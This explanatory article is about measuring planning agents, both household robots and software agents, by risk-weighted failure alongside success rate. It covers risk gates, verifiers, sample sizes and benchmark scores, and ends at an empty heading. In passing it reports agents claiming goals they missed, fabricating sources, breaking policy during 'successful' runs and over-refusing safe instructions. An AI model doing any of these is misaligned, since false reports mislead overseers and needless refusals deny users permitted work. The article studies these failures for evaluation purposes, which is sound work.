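# Risk-gated correction in planning agents: why success rate and risk-weighted failure must be measured separately

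## Planning agents, success rates and risk

A planning agent is a system that turns a goal into a sequence of actions and carries them out. Examples include a robot that clears a kitchen table and a program that edits files and sends commands to a company's servers. An agent whose actions move a robot or a simulated body is called an embodied agent. Developers usually grade planning agents by success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the stated goal. Success rate counts all failed tasks equally, whether the result is a cold meal or an injury, and does not include damage the agent causes while reaching a goal.

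Suppose a household robot with wheels, an arm and a camera carries cups, heats food and handles knives. When someone asks it for warm soup, the request is the goal and the camera image of the kitchen is an observation. The robot uses both to produce a plan: take the bowl from the fridge, put it in the microwave, heat it for two minutes, and bring it to the table. Its first action is to open the fridge. The next camera image is feedback because it shows whether the door opened or stuck. If the door stuck, the robot has to change the rest of the plan.

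In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide this loop into five functions: perceive, anticipate, plan, act and verify. Anticipation estimates what an action would cause before the agent takes it. Verification follows the action and ends in a verdict such as continue, retry, replan or fail. The same functions describe a software agent that clicks through a web form, but its mistakes are often easier to undo than a robot's. The software agent can sometimes go back to a saved state, although a payment may be irreversible. A robot that has spilled soup must plan its next actions around the spill.

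### Planner and controller

The planner chooses the steps, and the controller carries out each one, such as "pick up the bowl", by computing joint movements many times a second. In the design that *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes as dominant for embodied agents, a language model, often one that also takes images, selects high-level skills, and conventional or learned controllers execute them. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a current example, plans multi-step tasks and, according to Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), passes motor execution to a separate vision-language-action model, a network that maps camera images and an instruction to movements. Some systems use a single network as both planner and controller.

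Planning and execution can fail separately. If the plan puts an unopened tin of soup in the microwave, the arm may execute every movement perfectly and still start a fire. If the plan is sound but the wrist tilts, the soup can spill on someone. Errors also pass between the layers. Kim, Park and colleagues (*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, 2026) point out that a planning mistake can have no visible effect until the robot touches the wrong object several steps later, so each step looks competent while the danger builds up. For the same reason, they do not accept a formally verified plan as evidence that the physical contact will be safe.

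### Success, safe success and safe stop

If the household robot completes 90 of 100 requests, its success rate is 90 percent, whichever ten it missed. Real success rates can be much lower. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 object-manipulation tasks, or about 42 percent.

Most manipulation benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) judge success by checking whether the object ends up where the instruction said to put it. This check can miss side effects along the way. In *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. The bottle falls when the robot moves the can, but the checker records a success because the can is on the plate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a moka pot reaches the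 burner after hitting another object.

In a safe success, the agent reaches the goal without breaking any safety condition. For example, the household robot delivers the tea without knocking anything over or swinging the cup above a child's head. What happens just after delivery also matters, because a cup left at the edge of the table may satisfy the request for a second and then fall. Luo and colleagues therefore hold the robot still and run their simulation for five more seconds after the goal test passes, to see whether anything slides or rolls.

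Failures need the same scrutiny, because some are safe stops, in which the agent halts, refuses or hands over without reaching the goal and without causing harm. The household robot makes a safe stop when it puts the knife down because a toddler has walked into the kitchen. If it drops the knife instead, it has also failed to finish the task, and a success rate counts both cases simply as failures. Hansen and Xu report similar stopping behaviour from Google's own tests, in which the Gemini model halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

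*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models in simulation, found that failed runs broke a safety condition far more often than successful ones did, so failures should not be assumed to be mostly harmless. Scoring should also avoid rewarding inaction, since a robot can avoid spills by never moving. *HygieneRoboBench* (2026), a benchmark for household planners, therefore gives credit for a rejection only when the request could not go ahead, and records incorrect rejections separately.

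### Consequence and risk

Consequence means how bad the result is if an action goes wrong, rated on a stated scale. *MARS* (2025), a system for assistive robots, grades hazards 1, 2 or 3, then adjusts their priority for the number of people affected and for whether the hazard blocks a passage or concerns a single object. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for the company's coding agent, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

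Risk is the probability that an action goes wrong multiplied by its consequence. Suppose the household robot has a 1 in 10 chance of spilling a cup of cold water, with a consequence of 1 on a ten-point scale, and a 1 in 50 chance of dropping a knife beside someone's foot, with a consequence of 10. The risks are 0.1 and 0.2. The knife is five times less likely to go wrong and carries twice the risk. (The numbers are invented, and in practice both factors are estimates that can be badly off.)

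These ideas about risk originated outside AI. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of quantitative risk analysis, defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A common simplification, taught in engineering textbooks such as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, multiplies likelihood by consequences to give an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this expected value alongside an older quantitative sense of risk, which is simply the probability of an unwanted event.

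Robot motion planning has often used that narrower sense. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, define the risk of a path as the probability that the robot does not finish it. They multiply together the chances of getting past each hazard at each point, given the path so far, and subtract the product from one. A path with ten stages, each with a 1 percent chance of a crash or a jam, therefore has a risk of about 9.6 percent. The earlier planners they review mostly limited the probability of hitting an obstacle, or treated risk as a penalty to trade against reward. Minimising the probability of not finishing is sensible for a rescue robot in a collapsed mine, where the main worry is losing the robot. In a kitchen this measure leaves out too much, because a robot that gets stuck with an empty cup and one that tips over with a pan of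 boiling water have both failed to finish the path.

### Verifiers, corrections and gates

A verifier examines a proposed action or plan and accepts or rejects it. For the household robot, it could be a fixed rule against metal in the microwave, a simulator that runs the movement in advance, or a second language model that reads the plan. A correction is any change to a proposed action or plan before or during execution. Corrections include repairs, such as swapping the tin for a glass bowl, and replanning, such as making a new plan after the fridge door sticks. Knowing which component made the error helps, and *SafeMind* (2025) describes an agent that identifies the source and sends feedback to the planner or the executor accordingly.

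A verifier and a correction step usually work in a loop. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, illustrate this with a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, now a very old model, planned how to rearrange stacked blocks. 40% of its first plans were valid. A separate program checked each plan against the rules of the puzzle and sent back the errors, and after revision 88% were valid. The higher figure measures the planner together with its checker, so measuring the planner alone requires recording its plans before any correction.

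A risk gate is a rule that scores a proposed action for risk and either lets it run directly or sends it to a safer check. The household robot's gate would let the action with the cup of water run and send the one with the knife to the check. The safer check might be a slow simulation or escalation, which means passing the decision to a person or a stronger system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a short program that works roughly this way. A learned policy proposes an action, a model predicts the next ten steps, and a verifier scores the result. The program replaces the action with a safe one if it would break a hard constraint, requires a person's approval if the score is uncertain, and otherwise runs the action as proposed.

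A confidence gate resembles a risk gate, but it routes actions by how unsure the agent is and ignores the consequences of error. KnowNo, a method for robot planners that Samani and Atkeson discuss, is a well-developed example. The language model scores several candidate actions, and the system keeps those above a threshold that its designers calibrated on instructions with known answers. The robot acts if one candidate remains and asks the user if several do. This works well when someone says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups on the counter. But with the numbers above, a confidence gate that checked only the less certain action would check the one involving cold water and let the one involving the knife proceed.

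### The cost of checking everything

If thorough checks took no time or computation, every action could go through one and a gate would have no purpose. Some checks are nearly that fast. *GARV* (2026), a method for verifying robot plans, timed calls to a rule-based monitor, which averaged 0.54 milliseconds for plans as written and 0.69 milliseconds for plans with their implied actions filled in. These times exclude filling in the actions and all language-model calls. The rules themselves are fast enough for a robot to run on every action.

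Checks that reason about a situation take longer. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a logical reasoner takes one to two seconds per plan step, which the paper describes as acceptable before execution but too slow for quick reactions. Checking the steps in parallel reduces the total wait to the time taken by the slowest step. *EVE* (2025) uses vision-language models to check a robot policy's actions, which takes 3.59 seconds per step with a smaller model and 11.59 seconds with a larger one. The controller in *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) issues a command every 66.7 milliseconds, so it would issue more than fifty commands while the smaller EVE model checked one step, and a tilting cup could spill in that time. The verification in *Looking Back to Move Forward* is much lighter, adding about 24 milliseconds to a delay of 95 milliseconds.

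Computation is a separate consideration, and using more of it can bring a modest gain in success rate. In the EVE tests, the robot policy succeeded in 67.1 percent of tasks without a verifier, 70.7 percent with the smaller checking model and 72.2 percent with the larger. Moving from the smaller model to the larger added 1.5 points but roughly tripled the delay. The time per task also depends on how often a check runs. A rival method's check needed only 1.01 seconds, but it scored actions at every step and EVE did not, so the two methods took about the same time per task.

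Human attention runs out faster than computing power. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, and the share fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session to about 5 percent when it appeared after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was comparing its own product with these testers and had a reason to want them to do badly, but the decline is what one would expect of anyone answering dozens of prompts. If the household robot asks permission to handle every cup, its owner will probably approve a request to handle the knife without reading it.

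Safety checks can also spoil good plans. *MADRA* (2025) reports that safety prompts led a single language model to refuse up to 40 percent of safe household instructions. In *IS-Bench* (2025), an instruction to reason about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for taking precautions in time from 30.3 to 62.9 percent, but task completion fell across the tested agents. Both results come from 2025 models, and newer models may do better on either measure.

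Whether a check is worth running therefore depends on what it catches. In the blocks experiment, GPT-4 also served as a verifier. It checked 100 plans, 45 of them invalid, and rejected only seven of the invalid plans and one valid one. Samani and Atkeson argue that the check is worthwhile only if avoiding those seven failures matters more than the effort of running 100 checks and the loss of a valid plan. That is very unlikely if the failures are seven misplaced toy blocks, but it could easily be true if they are seven badly held knives. This difference is a reason to base the gate on the consequences of failure.

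The problem became urgent when language models began planning for robots, which Chen and colleagues date to 2022. A language model will propose steps for almost any request, including ones no engineer foresaw, so designers can no longer set the mix of harmless and dangerous actions in advance. This raises three questions. How can an agent's success rate stay the same while its failures on the most important tasks increase, or even double? How should a measure of failure account for harm? Do risk gates still reduce that harm once their own delays, errors and refusals are counted?

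## How a success rate can hold steady while failures on risky tasks double

An overall success rate is an average, so a gain on one group of tasks can cancel a loss on another. A developer can see this by sorting the tasks into risk classes, so that failures within a class would do roughly the same amount of harm. For the household robot, carrying cups and clearing plates might be low-risk, and handling knives and hot pans high-risk. The sorting should depend only on how much harm a failure would do. If it also depended on how often the robot fails, a task could change class whenever the robot got better or worse at it.

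The overall failure rate F is the sum, over the classes, of each class's share of the tasks multiplied by its failure rate:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here w₁ is the share of tasks in class 1, f₁ is the fraction of those tasks that fail, and so on for k classes. The shares add up to 1, and the success rate is 1 − F.

Suppose the robot attempts 1,000 tasks, 200 of them high-risk, before and after its developers change its software:

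| Class | Tasks | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Low-risk | 800 | 180 (22.5%) | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

High-risk tasks make up 20 percent of all tasks. Before the change, the robot fails 10 percent of them and 22.5 percent of the rest, so its overall failure rate F is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. After the change, it fails 20 percent of both kinds, so F is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The success rate stays at 80 percent even though the robot fails twice as many high-risk tasks. A measure that gave those failures more weight would have risen.

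The overall success rate stays the same when the high-risk share of tasks times the rise in their failure rate equals the low-risk share times the fall in theirs. Here there are four times as many low-risk tasks, so a 2.5-point fall in their failure rate offsets a 10-point rise in the high-risk rate. That fall removes only one low-risk failure in nine, and if high-risk tasks were rarer, an even smaller fall would be enough.

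The numbers are invented. Arithmetically, a planning agent's high-risk failures can double while its success rate holds steady, but no published comparison appears to report such a case, and how often it happens is unknown.

### Doubling without an offset

If failures on high-risk tasks are rare, they can double with little effect on the overall success rate, even if low-risk tasks do not improve. Suppose a robot succeeds on 80 percent of all tasks, 10 percent of tasks are high-risk, and the robot fails 5 percent of those. High-risk failures then contribute 0.1 × 0.05, or half a percentage point, to the overall failure rate. If they double and nothing else changes, the success rate falls from 80 to 79.5 percent.

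Most tests are too small to detect a drop of that size. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of a success rate s on n independent tasks as √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95 percent confidence interval as s ± 1.96 standard errors. At 80 percent success on 1,000 tasks, the interval is about ±2.5 points, five times the drop. For the difference between two systems tested separately, it is about ±3.5 points. Many tests use far fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 76 of 182 manipulation tasks, which gives an interval of about ±7 points even if all the tasks are independent.

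Test requests are often not independent. Twenty requests in the same simulated kitchen share its layout and lighting, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. On one of these tests, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models produce standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

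### Harm during successful runs

Failures on risky tasks can also double without changing the success rate if the success checker misses side effects. Suppose the robot completes 180 of the same 200 high-risk tasks both before and after a change, but burns or cuts someone in 18 of those 180 runs before the change and in 36 after it. The success rate on high-risk tasks is 90 percent both times, so even breaking down success by risk class would not reveal the added harm. Safe successes fall from 162 to 144, but only a test that records harm during the run can count them.

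This hidden group can be large among software agents. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three 2025 language models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with airline and shop tasks. They counted a success only if the agent also met six conditions, such as following company policy and reporting data accurately. Between 27 and 78 percent of the original successes failed at least one condition. Cao and colleagues call these corrupt successes.

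Removing corrupt successes also changed the ranking of the models. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68 percent of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61 percent, but without corrupt successes the figures were 16 and 27 percent. A shop that switched from Kimi to Mistral would have seen its success rate rise by 7 points while corrupt successes rose from 34 to 52 percent of all tasks.

These rates do not measure harm. The researchers acknowledge that their test ignores severity, so a misquoted refund rule counts as much as a forbidden transaction. The judge was also a language model, GPT-5, although the researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and agreed with about 94 percent of its verdicts.

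*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes corrupt successes from false successes, in which the agent claims to have reached a goal it missed. A checker that inspects the final state will catch false successes but can miss corrupt ones.

In simulation, a physical fault can even raise the success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a case from D-Grasp, a grasping system. If the grasp it copies has fingers sunk deep inside the object, the object can get tangled in the simulated hand so that it cannot fall. The simulator then records a secure hold that no real hand could reproduce.

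Greater ability may also increase harm, because an agent that fails early never reaches the dangerous step. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which scores success and safety together, reports tests in which agents rarely took the risk-triggering actions in high-risk tasks. Safety scores from such tests are weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do. It therefore helps to record whether each success and each failure was safe or unsafe, as the benchmark does.

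### What can push a system there

Developers can cause either pattern unintentionally by tuning for average performance. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) notes that developers usually train models this way and that such models can do badly on important subclasses. That evidence comes from image classifiers, so applying it to planning agents is an inference, but a fairly safe one wherever a team chooses between prompts or software versions by their success rates. In the 1,000-task example, such a team would have no reason to prefer the earlier version. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that mean success is a convenient target for optimisation in agents too.

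Replacing the underlying model is a common cause of such a change. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip as the reverse. When there are equal numbers of each, the success rate stays the same. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested six pairs of language models and found that the old model's low confidence only partly explained which cases the new model got wrong, and explained less on harder tasks. Retesting only the cases on which the old model was unsure would therefore miss some of the new errors.

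Correction can make the problem worse if it targets the most frequent errors instead of the most harmful ones. This is an inference, and no study directly supports it. Before the change in the example, nine out of ten failures were low-risk, so a team that ranked failures by frequency would start with those. Suppose the robot can make only a limited number of checks each day, and the team moves checks from knives to cups. If the move prevents 20 failures with cups but allows 20 more with knives, success stays at 80 percent. If it prevents 21 failures with cups, success rises by a tenth of a point, and the change looks like an improvement by that measure.

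An overall success rate is more likely to hide failures on risky tasks when the test set contains few of them. The closest measured parallel is a medical model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, which Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. Untreated patients are the ones whose lives are in danger, but 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected treated patients.

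In the same study, a hip-fracture model missed 1.9 percent of all fractures and 10 percent of the subtle ones, which made up 6 percent of the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that this pattern is likely to recur in medicine because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones. Household tasks may well be similar, since most requests to a robot are harmless. The X-ray results support the claim that a good average can hide poor performance on a dangerous minority of cases. But they compare groups of patients at one time, so they do not show one group getting worse while the average holds steady.

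### How many high-risk tasks a test needs

To detect a doubling, a developer has to compare failure rates within the high-risk class. The usual formula for the number of tasks per system, when two systems run on separate sets of tasks, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 percent. For failure rates of 10 and 20 percent, n is 196, or about 200 high-risk tasks per system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives about 356 trials for telling 60 from 70 percent success, close to the 353 that this formula produces.

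The formula also shows how much harder it is to detect a rise in high-risk failures from the overall success rate alone. In the example without an offset, high-risk failures rose from 5 to 10 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 430 high-risk tasks per system, while detecting the resulting fall in overall success, from 80 to 79.5 percent, takes about 100,000 tasks per system.

Robot experiments are usually far smaller than either number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reviewed 113 papers on methods, 89 of which included a real robot. Nineteen of the 89 gave no trial count, and among those that gave one for each task or condition, the most common was 10. *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, puts the usual number at 10 to 20.

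With 20 high-risk trials per system, a doubling from 2 failures to 4 is very weak evidence of a real difference. The 95 percent interval around 2 in 20 runs from about 3 to 30 percent, and the interval around 4 in 20 from about 8 to 42 percent. If the two systems were equally reliable and had six failures between them, the split would be four to two or more uneven about two times in three. A true doubling would typically produce the same result, so the result is not evidence of safety either.

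Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, and ran each task five times. Repetition reduces the noise that comes from an agent behaving differently on different attempts, but it can't show whether 26 other tasks would have produced a different result.

Developers can get enough risky tasks by oversampling them. If 10 percent of ordinary requests are high-risk, a random sample needs about 2,000 tasks to include 200 high-risk ones. Developers could instead test the agent on 200 high-risk and 200 low-risk tasks, measure the failure rate in each class, and use the real shares, 0.1 and 0.9, in the formula for F. This gives an estimate of the success rate on ordinary requests and a usable failure rate for high-risk tasks.

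Simulation makes large samples practical, and for tasks involving knives or boiling water it may be the only acceptable way to collect them, but it has to reproduce failures faithfully. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, which are learned simulators that generate what a robot would see after each action. They looked at small scene changes, such as moving a basket, that sharply lowered a robot's success in a reference simulator. On one set of two-armed tasks, the world models understated the effect of these changes in 95.2 percent of the comparisons. A developer who relied on these models could miss the conditions in which the robot becomes unreliable.

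### Running both systems on the same tasks

A paired comparison gives the old and new systems the same tasks from the same starting conditions. Some tasks are hard for both systems, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. Miller notes that this gain in precision requires no extra runs when both systems already face the same tasks.

The comparison then depends on the tasks where the two versions differ. Suppose that, of the 200 high-risk tasks in the example, 10 fail under both versions, 10 fail only before the change, and 30 fail only after it, for a total of 20 failures before and 40 after. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, compares the 30 new failures with the 10 repaired ones and ignores the other 160 tasks.

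How much pairing reduces the sample depends on how often the systems disagree. With disagreement on 20 percent of tasks, as here, detecting the doubling at 80 percent power takes about 155 pairs. If all 20 old failures remained and the change only added 20 new ones, disagreement would be 10 percent and about 77 pairs would be enough. If the systems' outcomes were independent, pairing would not help and the number would return to about 200. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gets 57 pairs for a 20-point difference from the same kind of calculation, assuming 30 percent disagreement, a rate it says the literature does not report. Smaller differences take more pairs, and *PhAIL* estimates 600 to 1,500 for a 5-point difference.

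Matching the starting conditions is easy in software but laborious with a real robot, because someone has to put the pan back in exactly the same place. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so some tasks will flip between success and failure even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with this by first comparing two samples from the same model. A planning team could run the old version twice to learn how many new failures to expect from chance.

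Stopping early can further reduce the number of runs needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential test that checks the evidence as runs come in and needs up to 70 percent fewer runs than a fixed-size test. It stops even sooner when runs are scored for partial progress rather than plain success or failure. For risky tasks, the score would also have to measure harm, because a robot can make good progress towards making soup while holding the pan over someone's arm.

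### Reporting by risk class

To show the doubling, a results table needs one row per risk class, with the number of tasks, the failures before and after, and the tasks that newly failed or newly succeeded. Successful runs can still cause harm, so the table should also count harmful successes, and it should list safe stops separately from harmful failures. In medicine, *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) similarly calls for evaluating relevant subsets of images separately, and notes that performance can differ by more than 20 percent between them.

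Rabanser and colleagues come close to this for software agents. They report rule violations by severity and leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent. In their tests of 15 models, the newest had markedly fewer violations, and severe ones were rare.

Developers should choose the classes before they see the results, since almost any system will look worse on some group of tasks picked afterwards. Comparing several classes also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 23 percent for five independent comparisons at the 5 percent level. Tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, correct for this across all the comparisons, including any the user might have left out.

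Risky tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the risk. A knife is thin and awkward to grip, so a robot may fail with knives more often than with cups however carefully it plans. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) separates risk from grasp difficulty with four versions of a plant-watering task, in which a power strip is either present or absent and the grasp is either easy or difficult. Comparing versions with the same grasp isolates the hazard's effect on performance.

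Sometimes nobody has labelled the tasks by risk. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering program that groups X-rays by the model's internal features. For collapsed lungs, 17 percent of patients in a group with many errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in a group with few errors, a difference a doctor could have spotted by looking at the two groups. On a second dataset, of bones and joints, the program did not usefully separate the known subgroups. A household robot's developers can at least begin with a list of the objects and people in each task, which will identify most of the tasks that involve knives.

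## How risk-weighted failure is defined and calculated

A risk-weighted failure rate gives each test task a weight in proportion to the harm at stake. The score is the total weight of the failed tasks divided by the total weight of all the tasks:

R = (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here cᵢ is the weight of task i (c for consequence), and xᵢ is 1 if the agent failed that task and 0 if it did not. R ranges from 0, when the agent fails no tasks, to 1, when it fails them all. If all the weights are equal, R is the ordinary failure rate. The weight should measure only the consequence of failure, because the observed failures already reflect its probability.

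In the 1,000-task example, failures among the 200 high-risk tasks rose from 20 to 40, while failures among the 800 low-risk tasks fell from 180 to 160. If a low-risk task has a weight of 1 and a high-risk task a weight of 10, the total weight of all tasks is 200 × 10 + 800 × 1 = 2,800. The weight of the failed tasks is 20 × 10 + 180 × 1 = 380 before the change and 40 × 10 + 160 × 1 = 560 after it, so R rises from 0.136 to 0.200 while the success rate stays at 80 percent.

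How much R rises depends on the weight of a high-risk task:

| Weight of a high-risk task | R before | R after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.200 | 1.91 |
| Very large | 0.100 | 0.200 | 2.00 |

The score after the change is 0.200 at any weight because the robot then fails a fifth of both kinds of task. As the weight on high-risk tasks grows, low-risk tasks count for less, and the score before the change falls towards the high-risk failure rate of 0.100. The ratio of the later score to the earlier one therefore approaches 2 but never reaches it.

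Large weights also make the score noisier, because fewer tasks determine most of it. A standard approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights to give the number of equally weighted tasks that would have the same precision. With a weight of 10 on high-risk tasks, the 1,000 tasks are equivalent to about 377 equally weighted ones. With a weight of 100, they are equivalent to about 216, hardly more than the 200 high-risk tasks alone. If the two versions of the robot run on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the rise of 0.064 at weight 10 has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.051, so it is only just detectable.

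R also depends on the mix of tasks. If half the test tasks were high-risk, the robot's score before the change would be 0.111 instead of 0.136, even though the failure rate within each class stayed the same. Developers should therefore compare scores only between tests with the same mix. If they have oversampled risky tasks, they can correct for this by multiplying each class's weight by its share of ordinary requests and dividing by its share of the test tasks before calculating R.

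### Weighting the task or the harm

The weights above belong to the tasks, and developers fix them before the test according to what could go wrong. Alternatively, developers can record the harm that each run actually caused, on a scale such as 0 to 10, and average it over all the runs. The two methods can disagree sharply about a single task. Suppose someone asks the household robot for a knife, and the task has a weight of 10. (The harm ratings are invented.)

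| What happens | Counted by task weight | Counted by harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the knife safely | 0 | 0 |
| It delivers the knife but cuts someone's hand | 0 | 5 |
| It puts the knife down because a toddler walks in | 10 | 0 |
| It drops the knife and misses everyone | 10 | 0 |
| It drops the knife on someone's foot | 10 | 8 |

Weighting by task penalizes the safe stop as much as the injured foot. It also gives no penalty for the cut hand, a harmful success, because the robot reached its goal. Weighting by harm corrects both mistakes but scores the near miss the same as a safe delivery. That score is misleading because a robot that drops knives will eventually hit someone, and a short test may end before that happens.

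Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer-service software agent that skips the identity check because the caller offers a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so nobody is harmed, but an impostor who guessed a reference could have got through the same way. A measure of actual harm would miss this breach, so they also count broken rules.

A compromise is to keep the fixed task weights but set x to 1 whenever a run breaks a safety condition, whether or not the agent reaches the goal. The cut hand, the near miss and the injured foot then each count as 10, and the safe stop counts as 0. This score counts dangerous runs even when no one is hurt. It does not distinguish a small cut from a severed finger, so a record of the actual injuries is still useful.

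If a score counts only harm, an agent can do well by doing nothing. In a toxic-text experiment in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), for example, a language model that returns no answer has a loss of zero. Evaluations have to report the safe success rate alongside the harm score to reveal such inaction.

Safe stops also vary in quality. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports separate rates for harmful violations, justified refusals and late refusals, in which the agent raises a concern only after it has broken a safety rule. For the household robot, a late refusal would be putting the knife down after cutting someone. *SABER* groups unnecessary refusals with ordinary failures under "incapability". This rightly gives them no credit, but it merges two different problems, since an agent that refuses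 too much may need a looser check, while one that tries and fails needs better skills.

### Published measures and what they hide

The simplest published approach sorts runs into a two-by-two table of success and safety. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office-style tasks. The agents reached the goal in 89.2 percent of runs, caused collateral damage in 15.2 percent, and did both in 11.4 percent. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

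| | No damage | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 77.8% | 11.4% |
| Goal missed | 7.0% | 3.8% |

The success rate is the sum of the top row, and the damage rate is the sum of the right-hand column. Neither shows how many runs succeeded without causing damage, which was 77.8 percent. About 13 percent of successful runs caused damage, compared with about 35 percent of unsuccessful ones. The table does not show how bad the damage was, and the 7.0 percent in the bottom left includes both safe stops and attempts that failed harmlessly.

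The figures in such a table depend heavily on what counts as damage. Many of the successful runs counted as damaging came from tasks with ambiguous instructions, where it is less clear what the agent had permission to do. On the 156 tasks with unambiguous instructions, only 4.1 percent of successful runs caused damage.

#### Completion under policy

An older measure reduces the table to its safe-success cell. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, tested agents that operate business websites and attached rules to each task, such as asking before deleting a customer record. Their completion under policy is

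CuP = tasks completed with no rule broken / all tasks

Completion under Policy (CuP) counts a completed task only if the agent broke no rule, however trivial. The three agents tested, now long outdated, averaged 24.3 percent on completion and 15.0 percent on CuP. CuP gives no credit for reckless completion or needless refusal, so neither extreme can score well. But it gives the same score of zero to an agent that correctly refuses and one that deletes the wrong record.

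CuP also tends to fall as designers add rules. An agent that obeys each of five rules 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, obeys all five only 77 percent of the time. In the tests of Levy and colleagues, CuP fell from 18.2 percent on tasks with one active rule to 7.1 percent on tasks with five or more, although those tasks may have been harder in other ways. CuP can therefore drop after a company adds ten minor rules even if its agent has not become more dangerous.

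The benchmark also has a partial version of CuP, which gives credit if the agent passes at least one of the task's success checks and breaks no rule. Its third measure, the risk ratio, divides the number of violations of each kind by the number of rules of that kind. This ratio measures only the frequency of violations, although the paper describes it as an indication of severity.

#### Completion minus a penalty

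Sun (2026), in *SQBench*, a benchmark of office and business tasks, subtracts a penalty for risky behaviour from a completion score between 0 and 1:

performance = max(0, completion − risk penalty)

The penalty depends on the type of fault. The penalty is 0.2 for an opaque process, 0.3 for wasted effort, 0.4 for a broken format, 0.8 for fabricated facts, and 1.0 for crossing a safety or authorisation boundary. If a run has several types of fault, their penalties add up. In one of the benchmark's runs, an agent wrote a complete market report with source links that could not be verified, and scored 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20.

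The 0.20 alone does not distinguish that report from an honest one that is a fifth finished. Because scores cannot fall below zero, an agent that finishes the task after crossing a safety boundary gets the same 0 as one that delivers nothing and harms nothing, and any further faults leave its score unchanged. The penalties also ignore how serious a fault is within its type, so reading one file without permission carries the same penalty as wiping a database.

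SQBench also has a strict pass, which requires full completion and no penalties. Of 2,348 fully completed runs, 113 failed this test. Sun reports the counts for each type of fault, and 92 of the 113 runs had a penalty for wasted effort. A shortfall in strict passes may therefore reflect wasted effort more than danger.

#### Compliance and harm severity

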